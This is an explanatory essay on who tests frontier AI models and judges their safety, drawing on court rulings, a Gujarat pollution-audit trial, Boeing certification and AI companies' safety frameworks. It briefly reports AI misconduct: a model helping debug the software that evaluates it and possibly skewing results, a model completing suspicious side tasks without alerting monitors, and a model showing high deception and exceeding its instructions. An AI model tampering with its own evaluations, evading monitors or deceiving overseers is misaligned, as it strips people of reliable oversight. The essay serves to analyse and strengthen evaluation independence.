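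The exercise also exposed a fault in OpenAI's automated grader. On one set of attempts to bypass safety training, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the supposed failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader tended to pass blunt refusals and fail subtler ones. When a landlord asked for help disguising discrimination, the grader passed a Claude model that refused outright but failed another that recommended applying the same lawful criteria to every applicant. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

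OpenAI didn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that its researchers had developed the grader while looking mostly at how OpenAI's models refuse. If so, there was no favouritism, but the effect was the same because the outsider lost marks for an unfamiliar style. Anyone who read only the scores would have believed in a safety gap that was mostly an artefact of the grading.

A company's tests can also favor outside models when the tests are built from failures of the company's own models. For one test, human testers had found conversations that made particular OpenAI models break a developer's instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. Claude did very well, as OpenAI expected. Suppose testers collect 100 conversations in which one model fails, and a second model fails in only 20 of them. The second model may be safer, or it may fail in 100 other conversations that nobody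 looked for. To find out, testers would have to search for conversations that make the second model fail.

Cross-testing therefore works best when both companies run fresh searches for faults and people read the transcripts. The tester has a motive to find faults and probably has somewhat different blind spots from the developer, although models from different developers share many errors. Cross-testing also requires a competitor's consent. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

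### Models that work on their own tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence how its own abilities were measured, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

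This can go wrong even if the model has no bad intentions. Suppose an audit produces 1,000 transcripts, of which 30 show misconduct, and the long ones keep crashing the software. The model fixes this by discarding any conversation that runs past a time limit. This removes 100 transcripts, including 20 of the 30 that show misconduct, because misconduct tends to come late in long conversations. The reported rate falls from 3 percent to 1.1 percent (10 of 900). The software now runs smoothly, and the change looks sensible to a reviewer who reads it.

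Published scores depend on details like this. After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved the program that detects cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web. The new version caught three more cases, and the model's best score for a single agent fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. Anthropic published this small correction. A mistake in counting rare but dangerous behaviour could matter much more, because the only evidence may be a handful of transcripts.

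Anthropic judged that the risk with Opus 4.6 was not significant. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that coherently pursues dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence for it came through software the model had helped to repair.

Anthropic also considered Opus 4.6 very unlikely to be capable of hiding harmful goals from its assessment, according to a review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If true, this would remove the circularity, because a model that can't deceive the testers can't deliberately exploit their software either. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and Opus 4.6 is already better than its predecessor at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated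 monitors, according to the system card. Testing by outside bodies helps more directly, as long as they run their own software.

A company can also give the work to an older model. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of that model's part in the system card for its successor Claude Mythos Preview, lists it as a grader and a reviewer of transcripts. This reduces the risk that a model tampers with its own tests, because an older model can't be preparing the tests for its own release. It doesn't remove other risks, since the older model may still share faults with its successor or judge it leniently.

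A company can also check the test software itself. Gupta and colleagues' oddly instructed models are useful for this as well as for comparing testers. The company can keep a few models with known faults and rerun the audit on them after every change to the code. If a repair discards the worst transcripts, the results for those models will suddenly improve even though the models haven't changed. The new model should have no part in choosing the faults or writing the check, and someone outside the team rushing to release it should review the result.

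## What do courts, auditors and regulators show about separating roles?

Courts, auditors and regulators have long tried different ways of having outsiders review a team's work, but their experience is uneven evidence. Court rulings show which arrangements judges will tolerate, but not how often those arrangements produce wrong verdicts. Official inquiries usually follow a disaster, so they examine arrangements that failed and seldom similar ones that didn't. The best evidence is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India, which measured the auditors' errors and then changed their incentives.

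### A judge who earned nothing from an acquittal

In the 1920s Ohio let village mayors try people accused of breaking the state's Prohibition law anywhere in the county. Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people in a county of more than half a million, heard these cases without a jury. If he convicted a defendant, he kept the court costs the defendant paid, on top of his salary, but he received nothing for the case if he acquitted. The prosecutor and the detectives took a percentage of the fines.

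Pugh convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid the fine and costs. Prisoners worked off their debt at 60 cents a day, so the fine alone would take 167 days to work off.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Tumey's conviction for two reasons. First, Mayor Pugh, who tried him, earned $12 from the case and about $100 a month from all such cases. Second, Pugh was responsible for the finances of the village, which kept a large share of the fines. His court had collected more than $20,000 in fines in under eight months. When a majority of the voters petitioned against the "Liquor Court", Pugh answered that he would keep it going if the village needed the money.

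The state's lawyers pointed out that Pugh had imposed the minimum fine, but the test was whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Nobody had to prove that Pugh had judged Tumey unfairly. The justices did not think a defendant should have to rely on a mayor ignoring $12, though some mayors no doubt would. The test is practical because anyone can find out how a judge is paid, while a single verdict rarely reveals whether the judge was biased.

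Two later cases show how far the rule extends. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by a mayor who had only judicial duties and earned the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted, even though fines went into the fund that paid him. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the mayor took no share of the fines, but the Court ruled against him because his village depended on them for much of its income. The defendant could have had a new trial in a higher court, but the justices held that he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time.

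### An investigator who also decides

A judge with no financial stake in a verdict may still be reluctant to conclude that a case they spent months building was wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) concerned a Wisconsin board of practising physicians that investigated doctors and could also suspend their licences for up to three months at a time.

In 1973 the board investigated whether Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under a false name, let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic and split fees illegally. Witnesses testified at a closed hearing, which Larkin's lawyer could attend but without cross-examining anyone. The board then scheduled a second hearing, with full rights of defence, to decide whether to suspend him. A lower court stopped the second hearing because the board would have been ruling on charges from its own investigation.

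The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that the board's members were honest and asked Larkin for evidence of bias beyond the fact that they had investigated him. It noted that judges often issue an arrest warrant after finding good grounds for suspicion and then preside over the trial. The two decisions involve different questions, and Larkin could have contested the evidence at the second hearing.

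That last point separates his case from the earlier *In re Murchison* (1955), in which a judge questioned witnesses in secret and then tried them himself for contempt. The judge probably relied on his own impressions of what had happened in the closed room, which no defence lawyer could test. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the court also ruled that a judge may not hear a case in which he had earlier made a critical decision as prosecutor.

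American law is therefore much stricter about a judge's financial interest in a case than about prior involvement in it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, *Withrow* has shaped the accepted view of federal agencies for decades. But a presumption of honesty only assigns the burden of proof; it doesn't establish that investigators judge their own cases as well as a newcomer would. After losing in the lower court, the Wisconsin board itself began giving each investigation to one member and keeping the others away from it, an easy precaution that the Constitution turned out not to require.

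### A wall inside one agency

Congress had already written a similar precaution into Section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which applies to many agencies that investigate, prosecute and decide cases. In a deceptive advertising case, for example, an agency investigator collects the evidence and a staff lawyer argues against the company. An administrative law judge, who also works for the agency, holds the hearing and writes the first decision. The agency's commissioners approve the complaint at the start and hear any appeal at the end.

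The section puts three barriers around the decision.

- The investigator and the staff lawyer may not help to decide this case or a factually related one, or advise whoever does. They may still appear as witnesses or counsel in public proceedings.
- The hearing judge may not work under the supervision of anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.
- The hearing judge may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact. All parties must have notice and a chance to take part.

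The investigator still tells the judge what they know, but does so openly, so the company can respond. This avoids much of the usual drawback of separating the roles, which is that the judge knows less.

At some deportation hearings, a single immigration inspector questioned the person facing deportation, presented the government's evidence, and then drafted the findings and the order. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court found this practice contrary to the purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act.

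A federal appeals court, in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, described the section as an internal separation meant to minimise the unfairness of putting all these functions in one agency. The law journal article *Separation of Functions* (1984) explains that the restrictions apply only to staff below the agency heads, so the commissioners can approve a complaint and later decide whether it was justified. Congress also exempted decisions on initial licences and on the rates of public utilities.

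Daly's *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a distinction between impartiality, which is a tribunal's approach to the cases before it, and independence, which is the structure that protects this approach. An administrative law judge may be entirely impartial but is only partly independent. She is shielded from the prosecutors, but she has the same employer as they do, and the commissioners who approved the complaint can overrule her.

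### The case for letting people judge their own cause

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. The maxim's leading precedent in English common law is Bonham's Case of 1610. A college of physicians could fine and imprison people who practised without a licence, and it kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Coke objected that the college was both judge and party. Wisconsin's medical board also held both roles, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the arrangement. Vermeule concludes that impartiality is one good among several, and that lawmakers often have sound reasons to give some of it up.

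Sometimes they have no choice, because somebody must have the last word. If federal courts could not rule on the limits of their own power, state courts would end up ruling on the limits of theirs. When federal judges sue over cuts to judicial pay, every judge who could hear the case has a stake in it. The courts hear such cases anyway, on the principle that if everyone is disqualified, nobody is. (Vermeule is not convinced by this example, since the courts could also refuse to hear them.)

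In other cases an outsider is available but costs too much, knows too little or would gain too much power. At local tennis tournaments, players call the balls on their own side of the net until the final rounds because referees are expensive. A judge accused of bias is usually the first to rule on the accusation, partly because a second judge would have to learn the case. Members of Congress set their own salaries because the alternatives looked worse in 1787. Alexander Hamilton said that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," and state legislatures that paid members of Congress could have controlled them.

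Vermeule also argues that moving the decision to someone else is only one way to limit self-dealing. For example, each house of Congress may expel its own members. To keep a majority from using this power to remove its opponents, James Madison proposed requiring a two-thirds vote rather than giving the power to another body.

These are good reasons not to treat the maxim as decisive, but the fact that legislatures and courts often accept self-judging doesn't prove that it leads to good decisions. Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, object to judges ruling on their own bias and point out how badly people in general judge their own conduct. Self-judging may also fail to convince people even when the verdict is right. Take Care's post *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* observes that an innocent president who ended an investigation of himself could hardly persuade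 anyone who wasn't already convinced.

Vermeule reports that when tennis players make their own calls, self-serving calls become more common as the match goes on, because opponents have fewer points left in which to retaliate. Tournaments put their few referees where the stakes are highest, which seems a sensible rule wherever independent judges are scarce.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

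Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that auditing a textile plant, the most common kind, actually cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers changed four things for the other 233.

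1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges never audited plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the same clients.
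4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at control plants. Comparing these with the auditors' original readings shows how the auditors behaved when they did not expect to be checked.

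| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often audits found compliance than repeat readings did, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. At the control plants, auditors reported 7 percent of particle readings as over the limit, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. The auditors seem to have written down whatever number would pass without attracting attention. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but the 39 percent in the table shows that some misreporting continued.

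Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed scheme than at a plant that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants enlarge the estimated reduction. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real.

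The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Closure notices and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up over 70 percent of the regulator's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10 percent of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

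### Why the trial can't say which change mattered

Every treated plant got all four changes, so the trial measured their combined effect. The two groups would have differed in the same way if random assignment alone, or the repeat readings alone, had caused the whole difference. Testing every combination of the four changes would have taken 16 groups. With 473 plants, each group would have had about 30, too few to detect anything but very large effects.

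Reported pollution at treated plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, but it is a comparison over time, and something else could have changed that season. There is weaker evidence that auditors reported more accurately at control plants soon after a college checked one of their other clients.

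The four changes may also depend on each other, in which case none has a separate effect to measure. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money without auditing any better. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checking. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs will still invent the readings. Copying only the cheapest part of the scheme therefore may not produce a proportionate share of the result.

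The trial ran for two years in one heavily industrial state, and about 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. But few other studies trace such a reform from the auditors' incentives to its effect on pollution.

### One agency to promote and to regulate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. In 1961 the commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director. Like section 554(d), this change separated the roles among staff but not at the top of the agency, because the director answered to the same five commissioners who promoted nuclear power.

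Critics were not satisfied, and in the early 1970s they focused on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor after a major leak. Small-scale tests had gone badly, and at public hearings that began in 1972 some of the commission's own experts questioned whether its standards were adequate. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a different agency took over research and development. The Senate committee responsible for the bill presented the split as a response to criticism that regulating the industry conflicted with promoting it.

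The split did not solve the problem at once. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny investigated both the plant's operator and the new regulator. It found that the old promotional attitude still influenced regulation, and that the regulator, with its organisation, staff and attitudes at the time, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

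Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission. According to the Kemeny report, years without a serious accident had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. This looks more like a shared mistake than favouritism. The reorganisation removed a reason to go easy on the industry, but the staff still had to learn that they had been wrong about safety.

The successor agency also separates roles in its own civil fraud cases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Separation of functions*, staff who investigate or present a case may not judge it or advise on the decision.

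### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. For decades it appointed these employees individually. The manufacturer paid them, but they dealt directly with the FAA. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA.

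The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. This contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

Several official bodies then examined how the aircraft had won approval. One of them, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

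In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It also said that the delegates, Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, had an inherent conflict of interest. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the delegates knew about this and did not tell the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

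Not every inquiry blamed delegation itself. An advisory committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should improve delegation rather than abandon it. Manufacturers' engineers have the kind of expertise Vermeule has in mind, because they know their designs far better than an outside inspector could.

More separation might not have caught every error. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would promptly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation, without adequately considering how simultaneous cockpit alerts would affect them. FAA guidance permitted assumptions of this kind, so an independent inspector might well have accepted the same one. The simulator result, however, was evidence that the assumption was wrong, and it was not shared beyond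 people whose employer wanted the aircraft approved.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each new delegate and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with a delegate's work.

### Appointment, pay, re-checking and appeal

Boeing's delegates had formal authority from the regulator, but Boeing employed and paid them. In Gujarat, clients could replace their auditors even though the auditors worked for separate firms.

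The power to appoint matters largely because it usually includes the power to remove or not rehire. Vermeule cites Arizona, where in 2011 the governor and the state senate dismissed the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts. Random assignment takes this power away from everyone, including a regulator that has favourites. But it requires a supply of competent judges, and it wastes knowledge if each judge has to learn a complicated business from the beginning. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

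Pay can distort a verdict when it depends on the outcome, as Pugh's did, or when it is too low to cover the work. It can also affect judgments within a single organisation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

Re-checking doesn't have to cover every audit. Suppose an auditor falsifies reports for ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat visit. The auditor has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, chance of escaping every check. With only one false report, that chance is 80 percent, so random checks are much better at deterring habitual falsification than at catching a rare lapse. They also expose honest mistakes if the checker takes a fresh measurement, because a checker who only rereads the auditor's report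 may repeat the error.

An appeal requires someone who has both a reason to object and the information to do so. Tumey had a reason, and he took his case through four higher courts. But when an auditor passes a polluting plant, the owner is satisfied and the auditor gets paid. The people downstream don't know there is anything to appeal, and neither did the passengers on the 737 MAX. A right of appeal for the party being judged therefore corrects verdicts that are too harsh. Catching lenient verdicts requires either re-checks that don't depend on a complaint, or giving the people put at risk a right to challenge the verdict and access to the evidence.

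## What happens when an AI company sets the limits and decides whether they are crossed?

Boeing's delegates judged their employer's aircraft against rules the FAA had written. An AI company with a safety framework usually writes the rules too, and can rewrite them when a model comes close to breaking them. Companies have still held back models and added costly safeguards under this arrangement, but outsiders can't tell how often a limit should have stopped something and didn't.

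### From a risk to a threshold

Under a safety framework, the company makes seven decisions in sequence. It chooses which risks to cover, writes a threshold for each, picks the tests, decides how hard to push the model during them, interprets the results, decides about release and chooses what to publish. A lenient early choice can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, if the company leaves a risk out, no test of that risk can hold up a release.

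Companies don't all set limits on the same risks. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it removed persuasion and left that risk to other measures, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the thresholds, called critical capability levels, in its own *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model that was extremely good at manipulating people could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind, while OpenAI's framework had no threshold for that ability.

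To set a threshold, a company has to put a vague worry into words that somebody can apply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model meets the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, "few" means something like hundreds, and the team might have millions of dollars. This is more precise than most such definitions, but two careful people could still disagree about whether a given model meets it.

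The threshold for automated research has been harder to define. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if progress in AI doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

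Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. The original wording could have meant either that AI progress doubled in speed or that researchers became twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the first reading, which is harder to satisfy because doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress. In July it excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace is not a sign of the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

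That is a coherent reason. Still, the company settled both questions while its own models were getting better at research, and both times it chose the answer that makes the threshold harder to reach. An outside standard-setter might have chosen the same definitions, but it would have had no model release that depended on them.

### Choosing the tests and how hard to push

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this approach with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It had found that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The change is understandable, since models can outgrow a benchmark in a few months, but it means that nobody outside the company can know beforehand which result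 would count as crossing a threshold.

A test's result also depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to draw out what a model can do. They can give it better instructions, software tools, time to reason or several attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at one step of a cyberattack in 20 percent of attempts. With ten independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If an attacker can fail without consequence, the 89 percent figure is the relevant one, and a tester who allows only one attempt will make the model seem much safer than it is.

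This arrangement has gone wrong in practice. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its page of policy updates that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as giving the model repeated attempts or letting it reason step by step. One round of tests had finished three days late, and the tests in one area had not been designed to leave the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement, because it could not yet predict such margins with confidence.

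The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But the same company broke the rule, assessed the harm and relaxed the rule. A regulator might have agreed that the three-month interval produced rushed work, or it might have asked for more testers.

### When tests no longer rule a danger out

A low score on a good test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score is harder to interpret, since the test may be easier than the real task. As models improve, they get high scores on more tests, and deciding whether a limit has been crossed then depends on judgment.

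Under Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026, one threshold was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to set out the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that most of the automated tests for this ability had become too easy for the model. Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed the threshold mainly by surveying its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

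Staff who use a model every day know things about its weaknesses that no benchmark measures. But 16 people is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from the company's researchers, finding none who disagreed would be compatible with about 17 percent of all its researchers disagreeing. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, with colleagues who had built it. Anthropic conceded that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

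Anthropic had also sensibly made the judgment matter less by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. By publishing the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, it did much of the work that a crossing would have required. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced the entry-level threshold with the much higher one for automated research. In version 3.4, it acknowledges that earlier and more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding.

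In some uncertain cases, OpenAI has treated a model as if it had reached a risk threshold. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it said it was treating this programming model as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two thresholds, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Google DeepMind uses early warnings, which are test results below the critical level that prompt a closer look. Both practices allow for error in the tests, but the company still decides how much doubt is enough to justify caution.

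OpenAI's next uncertain case was more serious. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, the company could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model was at the Critical level. By September 1 it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

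OpenAI had promised safeguards, both during development and at release, that would "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed out that the 2025 framework did not yet specify what those safeguards were. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by mid-August, after Astra had neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI was therefore deciding what a Critical model required when it already had one to release. The overhead suggests that it didn't simply choose the least demanding safeguards.

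### Deciding on release and on what to publish

When a model crosses a threshold, the company must still decide whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk.

A company may accept that AI as a whole is creating a high risk but argue that its own model adds little, because competitors already offer something similar. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, in addition to the usual approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board. The extra approval is justified because every company in a race can make the same argument about all the others.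 OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly.

The company also decides how much outsiders may read. Anthropic can remove trade secrets, private information and anything that might help someone cause harm. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. Until July 2026, the rule was that all staff with ordinary clearance saw it, but Anthropic decided that some of the evidence was too sensitive for a growing workforce. That may well be right, though fewer employees can now notice if the public version is misleading.

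### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made the biggest documented change to a framework in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 24, 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had promised in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

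The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. It does promise to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
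- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument for its own. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic argued in its defence that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop, it said, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

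This argument about risk is hard to dismiss, but the new version is much weaker as a rule that binds the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second situation requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies. In the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless or secretive, neither promise requires a delay.

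Critics also objected that the earlier promise was written as unconditional, so people who relied on it had no reason to expect an exception for competition. GovAI is concerned, among other things, that the policy relies on self-reporting and that other companies may follow by weakening their own policies. But version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports and public safety goals, which give outsiders more to criticise. In April, Anthropic made clear that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

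### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A rule can also fail to constrain a company because the company decides what the rule means. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this classification also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, and that it had therefore broken California law.

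OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the company accepted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

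The ambiguity was real. The outside analysis of the 2025 framework had also said that High cyber capability would "probably" require safeguards against misalignment, at least for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's clarification has a different weakness, which is that it made a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy. In 2025, OpenAI was still developing tests for that ability and descriptions of its dangers.

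OpenAI published that interpretation of the framework together with the model it allowed the company to release. The people who wrote the framework may well have always intended it that way, but a company that wants others to believe this has to settle the wording before a release depends on it.

The dispute matters legally because of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties, including several publication requirements, fall on companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

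- A framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and make decisions. They must also follow it.
- Any significant change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.
- A report with each new model that summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in it.

Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

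Under such laws, a company that breaks its promises may be committing an offence, but it still decides what to promise. A developer with a strict, precise framework exposes itself to more complaints than one with a loose framework. SB 53 may therefore encourage vagueness, although public criticism discourages it. The law may also apply to a different document from the company's best-known one. Anthropic, for example, keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

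### Two decisions to hold back

Two events in the autumn of 2026 show that companies sometimes stop themselves. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for directions.

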